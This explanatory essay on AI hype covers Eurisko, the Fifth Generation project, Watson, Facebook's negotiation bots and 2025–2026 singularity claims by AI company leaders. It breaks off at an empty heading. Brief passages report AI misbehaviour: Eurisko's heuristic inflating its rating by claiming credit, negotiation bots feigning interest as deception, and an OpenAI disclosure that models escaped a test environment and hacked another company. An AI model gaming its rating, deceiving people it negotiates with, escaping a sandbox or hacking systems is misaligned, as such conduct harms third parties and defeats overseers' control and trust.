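Eurisko is an early example of an AI program credited with inventing parts of chips. In 1982 Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it had found novel designs for three-dimensional circuits. James Gibbons's laboratory at Stanford University could already build "high-rise" chips by layering silicon and recrystallizing it with a laser, but few people knew what to build with the technique. The three men suggested that any company or nation able to devote enough computing to such searches would be ahead.

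Eurisko stored each of its heuristics, or rules of thumb, as a set of labeled slots for details such as the rule's conditions, actions, worth and creator. It stored circuits and other concepts in the same way. The program kept a list of tasks, took the one with the highest priority, and applied the relevant heuristics, which could produce new tasks, concepts or heuristics.

Because heuristics had the same form as everything else, Eurisko could apply them to one another. One heuristic was to look for specialized versions of any rule that was sometimes useful but sometimes wasted time. That heuristic fit its own description, so Eurisko applied it to itself. One result was a new heuristic, which was to look for extreme specializations of rules that usually wasted time.

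For the circuit search, Eurisko built small devices out of cubic "tiles" of metal, insulator and three kinds of semiconductor. It then followed these steps:

1. Combine tiles, or change a known device, to make a new arrangement.
2. Work out which regions are electrically connected for each combination of inputs.
3. Match that behavior to a known function, such as a logic gate or a memory cell.
4. Rate the device by whether it saves space, time or power compared with known ones, and by its symmetry.

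In an earlier experiment, at a more detailed physical level, Eurisko quickly rediscovered the transistor and the diode. Lenat and his co-authors found this unsurprising because those devices were short expressions in the vocabulary they had chosen. With tiles, they first had Eurisko search without heuristics, at 0.9 seconds per device. Adding about a hundred heuristics raised the time per design to about 30 seconds, but the share of valuable devices rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. By those figures, a valuable device appeared every five minutes instead of every two and a half hours, a 30-fold gain.

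The size of the gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the article, Lenat and colleagues put the blind search's success rate below one in a billion. They can't have measured that directly, since at 0.9 seconds per device, thousands of hours cover only millions or tens of millions of devices. The evidence for the guided search is also limited. Six of its first twelve designs were valuable, and all six came from a single heuristic, which made existing devices more symmetric.

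Gibbons had already invented one of the designs independently and used it in the first high-rise chip. The most original design was a cross-shaped device that computes two logical functions at once, OR (on if either input is on) and NAND (off only if both are on). Gibbons fabricated it in April 1982, and it worked. A working laboratory device is better evidence than a simulation alone, but it is still far from a commercial chip.

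Eurisko also produced a design for a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, but the design did not work as drawn. Its makers found the reason when they laid out the design in colored shower tiles. While modifying its own code, the program had introduced a bug that made it treat the right edge of the design as joined to the left edge, upside down. The circuit would have worked on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that the program's attempts to change its own control code had always caused bugs. Its self-improvement was limited to things such as its heuristics and how it represented them.

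*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist Johnson (1984), makes more careful claims than its title suggests. Johnson wrote that the program arguably showed the rudiments of learning from experience and that the flip-flop might be of limited use. He also described a heuristic that gained a high rating by inserting its name as the creator of other, successful concepts. Later accounts have been less careful. A forum post, *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*, says that Eurisko "made leaps in the new field of VLSI design," meaning the design of chips with very many transistors.

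Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit, and Eurisko 40%, for winning a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Each morning he had reviewed the program's overnight ideas, rewarded good ones and removed mistakes. He gave no percentages for the chip work, in which people chose the tile model, supplied the starting concepts and rating criteria, found the error in the flip-flop and built the cross. The heuristic behind the best designs was a general one that Eurisko already had from other fields. Lenat and his colleagues also invented several devices by hand while putting their knowledge into a form the program could use.

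The cross never became a standard part of commercial chips. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Eurisko's code was not publicly available for decades, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Lenat built Cyc at a research consortium that American computer companies had founded partly in response to Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had begun a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason, converse and translate. Planners had called for machines that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when existing ones performed at most about 100,000. They also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

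This announcement was a plan, with no machine to demonstrate. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the plan in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* as a challenge to American leadership in computing. The United States and Britain started large programs of their own.

The project focused on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Its engineers designed parallel computers that carried out many deductions at once. By 1992 they had built several prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds near the bottom of the target range. They had also written an operating system and some capable theorem-proving software. But they had not produced machines that conversed or translated as planned. Japanese computer makers showed little interest in the results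 because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the project had cost more than $400 million and missed many of its goals. Kazuhiro Fuchi, its director, said that outsiders had exaggerated the aims. He was partly right, because the engineering work was narrower than the original vision, but Japan's own planners had set the goals for conversation and translation. The project reached a speed target, but that did not provide the knowledge those tasks required.

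### IBM's Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Beside his last answer, Jennings wrote that he welcomed "our new computer overlords," a joke adapted from *The Simpsons* that much of the press repeated. Within days IBM announced that it would develop a medical version with the software company Nuance and that it expected products in 18 to 24 months.

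Watson stored about 200 million pages of text. For each clue it generated many possible answers and used more than a hundred scoring methods to compare them with the evidence. A statistical model combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed only if that level was high enough. The method suited the quiz, where each clue has one short answer, nearly always the title of a Wikipedia article. Choosing a cancer treatment is different, because doctors have to interpret incomplete records and may reasonably disagree.

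In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it was using IBM's Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer." University auditors later found that the center had spent $62 million on the project without using the system to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a different cancer product, which doctors had trained largely on hypothetical patients.

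Watson did better at Manipal Hospitals in India, where its suggestions agreed with a panel of doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. However, agreement with doctors does not show that a system improves their decisions, and the study did not measure whether patients did better. Watson's quiz victory had not tested the skills that IBM was proposing to sell. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

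### Facebook's chatbots

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about training chatbots to negotiate. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had the programs bargain with each other and reinforced the choices that led to higher scores.

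This reward did not depend on good English. When the researchers let both programs keep learning, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. To prevent this, the researchers kept one program fixed while the other learned, and mixed in further training on human dialogue. The resulting negotiators sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later, which the paper calls deception.

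By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down its AI after the chatbots invented their own language, and some suggested that the researchers had acted out of alarm. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, called the coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The chatbots' language had in fact drifted, and the researchers stopped the drift because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people. Facebook continued to work on negotiation and dialogue.

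### Which features recur

The perceptron, Eurisko and Watson each demonstrated a narrow ability, and in each case someone attached a much broader forecast that the demonstration did not test. Telling left from right did not test whether the perceptron could read, Eurisko's dozen small devices did not show how to design a whole chip, and the quiz did not test Watson's medical judgment.

The exaggeration came from different sources. For the perceptron, the Navy and Rosenblatt made bold claims, and the press dropped some of the qualifications. IBM itself stretched its claims from a quiz show to medicine. Facebook's researchers made no grand forecast, but newspapers sensationalized their work. The Fifth Generation project had numerical targets and a deadline, so its shortfall was unusually easy to see.

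The perceptron's basic idea became central to AI, while logic programming and Watson's medical products fell far short of their backers' hopes. An exaggerated announcement is therefore a poor guide to whether the underlying idea will eventually succeed.

### When skeptics were wrong

Skeptics have made the opposite mistake by treating a machine's current failure as a lasting limit. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and argued that AI's methods were running into fundamental limits. In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had described only the programs of that time. This was true of his sentence about amateur chess, which critics often misreported as a claim that computers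 would never play well. But the report also gave readers little reason to expect such rapid progress.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a future "GPT-5000" would fail, because no text explains something so obvious. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could correctly say that the object would move. LeCun's broader argument, that text alone can't produce human-like intelligence, doesn't depend on this example.

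In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams and bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. In March 2023 OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, took the same midterm, and Caplan gave it an A.

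## What have AI company leaders claimed since 2025, and why might they say it?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stripe all used the word "singularity", variously placing it in the past, the present or the near future. Most did not define it. Observers have offered four main explanations: the speakers believe what they say, such statements attract money and staff, they give companies influence over regulation, and they express an ideology with religious features. Several can apply at once, since a person can profit from a sincere belief, and none of them shows whether the statements are true.

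### What they said

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording | Apparent sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, essay "The Gentle Singularity" | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Accelerating change along a smooth curve |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, posts on X | "we have entered the Singularity" | Undefined |
| May 19, 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Google's developer conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | The period leading to human-level AI |
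| July 25, 2026 | Altman, *Relentless* podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Undefined |
| August 19, 2026 | Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, letter to investors | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" | A sharp upturn in business trends |
| October 17, 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic, lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |
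| December 6, 2026 | Altman, *The a16z Show* | "on the eve of the singularity" | AI that makes discoveries at a great rate |

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman borrowed the phrase "event horizon" but not Vinge's idea that nobody can see beyond it. He predicted that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He described progress as a smooth curve, on which the singularity happens "bit by bit" and people get used to each advance. He called the use of AI in AI research only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no AI system was rewriting its own code autonomously.

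Altman's July remark came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, but it did not quote Altman defining it that way. He said only that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way."

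In December Altman said that "the SF crowd," presumably San Francisco's AI community, was right about the eve of the singularity, as quoted in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Over eighteen months he had described the singularity as past, then present, then still to come. AI did not become less capable between July and December, so he must have changed what he meant by the word or used it loosely. He may have meant a gradual transition in July and, in December, the effect of the next generation of models, which he expects to invent things that could not be invented before. In January 2025 he had posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side," and explained that it might be about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment happens.

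Musk's wording also varied. After announcing the singularity in January, he said by January 31 that it was in its "very early stages," commenting on a social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026). In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, pointed out that in 2024 he had predicted AGI by 2025 and later moved the date to 2026. It suggested that he was trying to link Tesla, whose sales were falling, to the enthusiasm for AI.

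Hassabis made the most cautious claim. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he told Albergotti (2026) that he and colleagues had debated whether to end a product presentation with the line, and that to him the word "means the era that we're in." In a conversation at Stanford, published in June by McDowell (2026), he said people would realize in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. The metaphor implies that the main change is still to come, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he expected AGI in four years or sooner.

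Clark gave the clearest definition. In a lecture published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described a future in which AI makes science and technology move so fast that people can hardly keep up, and said that "convincing evidence" had appeared that year that it had begun. This definition does not require AI to build its own successor. Clark had predicted in May that AI might do so by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). The evidence in his lecture was mainly examples, such as AI solutions to open mathematical problems and viruses designed with AI. These can show that AI contributes to science, but he would need to compare rates of progress over time to show that science as a whole has sped up.

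Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The article also noted that people still choose research goals, validate results and run the computing infrastructure.

### The business figures behind Stripe's letter

Stripe's letter is unusual because its signatories named the kind of evidence that persuaded them. Stripe (2026) said that long-established trends, such as how quickly people start new companies, had turned sharply upward, and that it had decided to take the change seriously. The company gave Kahn figures for three trends that began in January:

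- Incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe service that sets up companies in Delaware, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the largest jump in its history.
- The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.

These figures describe Stripe's customers, who are not a random sample of businesses. Atlas handles over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. If its share had doubled over the year, its count would have doubled even if the total number of new companies had stayed the same. Stripe wrote that its products, which it designed for programmers, had turned out to suit AI agents, so it probably attracts a disproportionate number of AI-assisted start-ups. Stripe acknowledged such selection effects when it explained why its customers grow faster than the economy.

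Government data show a smaller change. Kahn cites an analysis of Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents doing work that a founder would once have hired someone to do. If that is right, AI is having a real economic effect, but a 20% rise in one kind of firm is compatible with ordinary technological change. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* observed that AI's effects on productivity and employment were still barely visible in national statistics, and that the letter discussed the singularity almost entirely in terms of company formation.

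In the letter, Stripe also announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, a service that routes requests among AI models. The reported price was $7.5 billion, according to Payments Dive. The letter said the volume of text passing through OpenRouter was growing 9% a week, or doubling about every eight weeks. The Collisons also argued that staying private was a growing advantage "as we venture into the vicissitudes of the singularity." Stripe had reasons to describe the times as extraordinary, since it was explaining to shareholders why it was making an expensive purchase and why they still couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange. But its revenue did grow 41% in the first half of the year, so it did not invent the upturn it described.

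### Sincere belief

The best evidence of sincerity is what people said before they had an AI product to sell. Clark gave up his career in journalism when he was a Bloomberg reporter with no AI company to promote. On August 2, 2016, he told a colleague in a private message that he was leaving because "AI is more important than anything else." The colleague read the message aloud ten years later on a podcast, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

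Hassabis has said that he and his co-founders pitched DeepMind in 2010 with a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and that they "really meant it." He was recalling a pitch to investors, so the story is evidence of both ambition and salesmanship. Also in 2010, he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. DeepMind's founders used the event to meet Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

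Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second part, published in March, he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI did not exist until that December, although by May he was proposing to Musk that someone other than Google should build such AI first. Musk had warned publicly in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

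Patrick Collison, by contrast, argued in *The Atlantic* in 2018, with the physicist Michael Nielsen, that science was producing less and less for the money and effort spent on it. He seems to have since changed his mind about the pace of progress, or at least to see a break in the trend. A change of mind in response to new evidence is more informative than a belief held since youth, but Stripe's new evidence concerned companies rather than science.

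These records make it hard to believe that the leaders invented their expectations as a sales pitch. The records are weaker evidence for any particular claim that the singularity has begun. Clark's 2016 message, for example, was about the importance of AI and gave no date. People who expected great things from AI were also the most likely to start AI companies, so it is unsurprising that today's leaders have long held these beliefs, whether or not they are right.

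Clark's own economic forecasts rose sharply. In spring 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* reported that he expected AI to bring growth of 3–5%, far below the 20–30% some enthusiasts predicted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reported that in Bangkok he presented an internal projection that the US economy, now a little over $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The projection assumes that AI keeps improving, and it implies growth of 9% or 10% a year.

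Clark may have had a financial motive for giving the larger figure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). Forbes had estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion, as the Chinese business outlet 字母榜 reported in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). But Anthropic was also raising billions of dollars in the spring of 2025, when he gave the modest figure. He said then that he had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which could also explain why he raised his estimate.

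### Money and staff

Sociologists have studied how promises about a technology affect its development, a field they call the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente set out a central idea in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*. Someone announces that a technology is possible and important. Other people can't check the claim but fear falling behind if it is true, so they put the technology on their own agendas. Once they commit money and staff, the promise becomes a requirement for the people who made it.

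Van Lente and Arie Rip used the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chipmakers planned for the next doubling because they expected their rivals to achieve it, and this planning helped make the doubling happen. In a 2006 review, "The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology," Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente described how expectations coordinate groups that otherwise have little in common, such as researchers, investors and governments. They also discussed cycles of hype and disappointment, and noted that people close to the research often see more of its uncertainties than people further away. All of this can happen without anyone lying, and an expectation that attracts investment may turn out to be correct.

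News coverage from August 2026 shows how such an expectation can become more definite as it spreads. On August 1, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, spoke about recursive self-improvement (RSI) at the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley. The Information quoted him as calling RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" and headlined its report "Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'." Capex is capital expenditure, here mostly on data centers and chips. The Next Web then published *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, with the answer, machines that improve themselves, also in the headline.

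An audience member wrote the longest account of the talk for Lightsource (2026), a company that sells purchasing software to manufacturers. When the interviewer asked whether the spending was sustainable, Sekhon called it "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made." He said companies had found a way to turn energy into computing power and computing power into intelligence, and would keep spending as long as that worked. This reason doesn't depend on RSI, which in this account would speed up progress that was already under way. The headlines fairly connected his remark about a bet to his remark about RSI, but they made RSI sound like the sole purpose of the spending.

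Sekhon also conceded that current revenue does not support the spending, and warned of an "air pocket" in which the money is spent but the revenue never arrives. Lightsource estimates that the five largest buyers of AI data centers will spend $775–800 billion in 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, had just reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow, about $5.9 billion, according to The Next Web. When revenue does not cover costs, investors must be paying for something they expect later. A belief that AI will soon improve itself can therefore help keep investment coming, no matter who holds it or why.

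Staff and start-up money are also moving into RSI. Axios reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on RSI at OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues were leaving to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate research and to apply its system first to its own AI. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The Information's reporter had first heard researchers use the term in early 2023, but companies had begun using it in public only in recent weeks. The programmer Willison (2026) called RSI OpenAI's "new AGI." Researchers evidently discussed the idea well before companies used it as a selling point, so commercial motives explain the timing of the publicity better than they explain the idea itself.

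Leading AI companies have been raising money almost continuously, so nearly any statement they make will fall close to a deal. Altman made his December remarks on a podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Clark spoke a month before the planned share sale. These links are weak evidence that a particular deal prompted either statement.

### Influence over regulation

A leader who persuades officials that AI is about to transform the world also becomes someone they need to consult. Critics suspect established companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license powerful AI models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous."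 His position shifted toward lighter rules as US regulation became less likely, which suggests that circumstances influenced it. But he had asked for regulation in 2015, before he had an AI company to protect.

AI company leaders often paired their 2026 statements about the singularity with proposals for restraint. Clark told finance officials in Bangkok that AI needed unusually strict international rules and that they had only a few years to put safeguards in place, 财联社 reported. Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation nimble enough to keep up. Amodei told ABC News that Anthropic proposed to let the government block the deployment of unsafe AI in narrow circumstances. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a temporary, verifiable global pause in its report on AI-assisted research, but did not call for an immediate halt.

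Altman went further in December than in July. In July he had called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. In December, Sanders reported, Altman said he was not very confident that full RSI would go well for people, and said there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman described himself as a natural accelerationist and said he reached the conclusion with regret.

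Some commentators see such warnings as advertising, because they imply that a product is powerful enough to need special limits. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, read Anthropic's June report as a case for more computing power. *RSI Is the New AGI* argued that the idea of a pause encourages people whose fears are "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving." It also quoted Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the report.

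Warnings are a risky way to advertise because they invite laws that would bind the companies, and they may frighten customers. Some of the people asking for restraint also have little to gain from publicity. Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed.

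The proposals commit the companies to little until someone acts on them. Altman wants common limits, which would apply to OpenAI only if its rivals accepted them too. A company has good reason to want this, because stopping alone would let its rivals get ahead. The condition also lets him propose limits without slowing OpenAI's work. A common limit on automated research would be hard to enforce, because companies do this research in their own data centers, where competitors can't observe it. If one came into force, it could delay OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI gave inspectors access to its internal research, or backed a particular law that restricted that plan, that would be stronger evidence of its intentions than a podcast interview.

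### Ideology and religious hope

Some scholars look for the source of these claims in older beliefs about salvation and the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He found that both express dissatisfaction with the present world, confidence that a better one is coming, and the expectation of a new kind of body in which to enter it. In the technological version, people upload their minds or merge with machines. Geraci also argued that these hopes bring AI researchers prestige and public support, so his account overlaps with the financial explanation.

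Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more political argument in a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL bundle." The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements motivate the race to build AGI. They place AI enthusiasts and people who fear extinction from AI in the same tradition, because both treat superhuman AI as the decisive event in history. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks, since nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

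Some of the statements fit this explanation. In his essay, Altman predicts that some people will choose to "plug in" to machines and that "the merge happens slowly." Kahn notes that both Altman and Musk have described merging with computers as eventually necessary. Musk followed his remark about the early stages of the singularity by observing that humanity uses less than a billionth of the Sun's power, an idea that fits the cosmist tradition. Stripe's statement fits badly, because the Collisons distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and based their judgment on business data.

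The explanation's main weakness is that a belief can resemble a religious one or have unattractive origins and still be true. People can examine the premises of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion separately from the hopes its readers bring to it. Critics of Gebru and Torres also object that their label covers people with opposing aims. Many effective altruists fund research on the dangers of AI and favor slowing AI development, while Altman leads a company that builds AI. An ideology that is supposed to explain both positions can't by itself explain why someone chooses one over the other.

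### The critics of hype, and the replies to them

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the term "AI" is mainly a marketing label for a collection of unrelated technologies. They describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text with no understanding behind it. In their view, talk of superhuman AI helps companies sell automation that degrades people's work, and it distracts from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They advise readers to ask what a system automates, how its makers tested it and who benefits. To answer these questions about their singularity statements, Altman or Musk would have to name a particular system and result.

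Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a similar criticism of technology's critics. In a 2021 essay he described "criti-hype," criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Someone who warns that an app controls people's minds has accepted the seller's account of how well it works. By the same reasoning, someone who warns that the singularity has made AI uncontrollable is repeating the companies' boldest claim. Vinsel recommended first checking whether the technology does what its promoters say.

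Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, tried to test the claim against several definitions. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, and in his view the future has not become unforeseeable. For Good's definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, he used a list of ten demanding tasks from an earlier bet and judged that AI could do at most two. He also complained that none of the leaders had defined "singularity", and called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer choice. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson objected more narrowly that the models in the July incident were pursuing a task people had set them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

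Marcus is right that AI has not met the strongest definitions, but his test does not refute the weaker ones. Clark's claim about the pace of science, for example, could be true even if people can still switch AI off. Marcus's count of tasks may also be out of date, because he wrote in the summer, before OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical papers in October.

Defenders of the companies point to results that hype alone probably couldn't produce. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026, which Thompson considers the best single piece of evidence against the view that AI is a bubble. This growth shows that customers find the products useful enough to pay for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are merely a con, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are designing better AI systems.

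Some people with no AI company to promote hold views at least as dramatic as the leaders'. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Altman's essay as too calm. He wrote that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had long argued that current models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. Their views are not wholly independent, because they read the same announcements and talk to many of the same people, but a desire to raise money for OpenAI or Anthropic can't explain what they say.

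If critics treat both optimistic statements and warnings as advertising, nothing a company says could count against the marketing explanation. What a company gives up is more informative. ABC News reported that in April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Mythos because people could use it to break through cybersecurity protections. The decision meant giving up immediate sales, but by June Anthropic had made an equally powerful model available to some customers.

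## How does science fiction enter company announcements and press reports?

Science fiction enters news about AI through product names, references to films and novels, metaphors from physics, and verbs that credit a program with a result. The verbs matter most for judging evidence, because saying that a program "designed" something is a factual claim, unlike giving a product a name. Companies introduce much of this language, and journalists sometimes add to it or remove it.

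### Names

Elon Musk and his company xAI have confirmed two fictional sources for the chatbot Grok. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it wrote that it had modeled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic series about an electronic guidebook. In February 2025 Musk said the name comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which a man raised on Mars uses "grok" to mean understanding something completely. The evidence that other names come from science fiction is weaker.

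| Name | What it is | Possible science-fiction source | Other possible source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | xAI's chatbot | Heinlein's novel and Adams's series | None needed | Confirmed |
| Colossus | Computing cluster that xAI built in Memphis | D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* and its 1970 film version, in which a US defense computer seizes control | British codebreaking machines of the Second World War, or the statue at Rhodes | Inferred |
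| Stargate | Data center project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle | The 1994 film *Stargate*, about a portal to another planet | A US government program on psychic spying | Inferred |
| Hyperion | Meta's data center in Louisiana | Dan Simmons's 1989 novel *Hyperion* | A Titan in Greek myth | Inferred, and the myth is likelier |

Musk did not explain the name Colossus when he announced the cluster in September 2024, and OpenAI did not explain the name Stargate in its January 2025 announcement. Mark Zuckerberg announced Hyperion together with a cluster called Prometheus and referred to "titan clusters," which suggests the names come from Greek myth. Many other names have nothing to do with fiction. For example, OpenAI named its first chip Jalapeño, although it also called the chip an "Intelligence Processor" (OpenAI, 2026).

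Some companies have named themselves or their labs after recursive self-improvement (RSI). Two researchers who had led Google's AlphaChip project founded Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company, and Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* called recursive self-improvement a "holy grail topic." In Japan, Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announced an "RSI Lab." A press release from Amazon (2026) described the start-up Recursive as "building recursive self-improving superintelligence." In the same release, its chief executive, Richard Socher, said that its research system had already outperformed years of human optimization and that this advantage "will compound." The company's name applies both to the reported result, which others can check, and to the forecast.

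### Films, novels and black holes

On May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted the single word "her," the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. The software OpenAI demonstrated talked fluently and responded to a speaker's tone. The operating system in the film also has desires, outgrows its user and leaves him, so the allusion implied much more than OpenAI had shown. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the operating system, said she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew a voice that many listeners thought resembled hers. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had not intended an imitation.

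Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against this style in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace." He warned that a "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, leads people to take claims about AI less seriously. He thought the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and so puts off most people outside a narrow subculture, though he didn't consider the technologies impossible. He also wrote "powerful AI" instead of "AGI," a term he thought had picked up too many science-fiction associations.

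Amodei still drew on fiction. He took his title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, in which machines watch over people who have returned to nature, and he ended by discussing *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks. His January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, "The Adolescence of Technology," opens with a scene from the film *Contact*.

Altman's phrase "past the event horizon" comes from the physics of black holes, where an event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. A traveler crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special, which suits Altman's account of gradual change. But the metaphor also implies that there is no way back, and Altman gave no evidence for that. "Takeoff" similarly suggests a machine that has left the ground for good. According to The Next Web (2026), Google co-founder Sergey Brin has reportedly used "AI takeoff"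 inside the company to describe where gains in coding might lead.

A borrowed term is more useful once it has a quantitative definition. The 2026 paper on "recursive criticality," for example, defines a threshold for self-reinforcing progress that researchers could try to measure. Altman's "event horizon" has no such definition, so nobody can check whether he was right.

### Verbs that make a program the author

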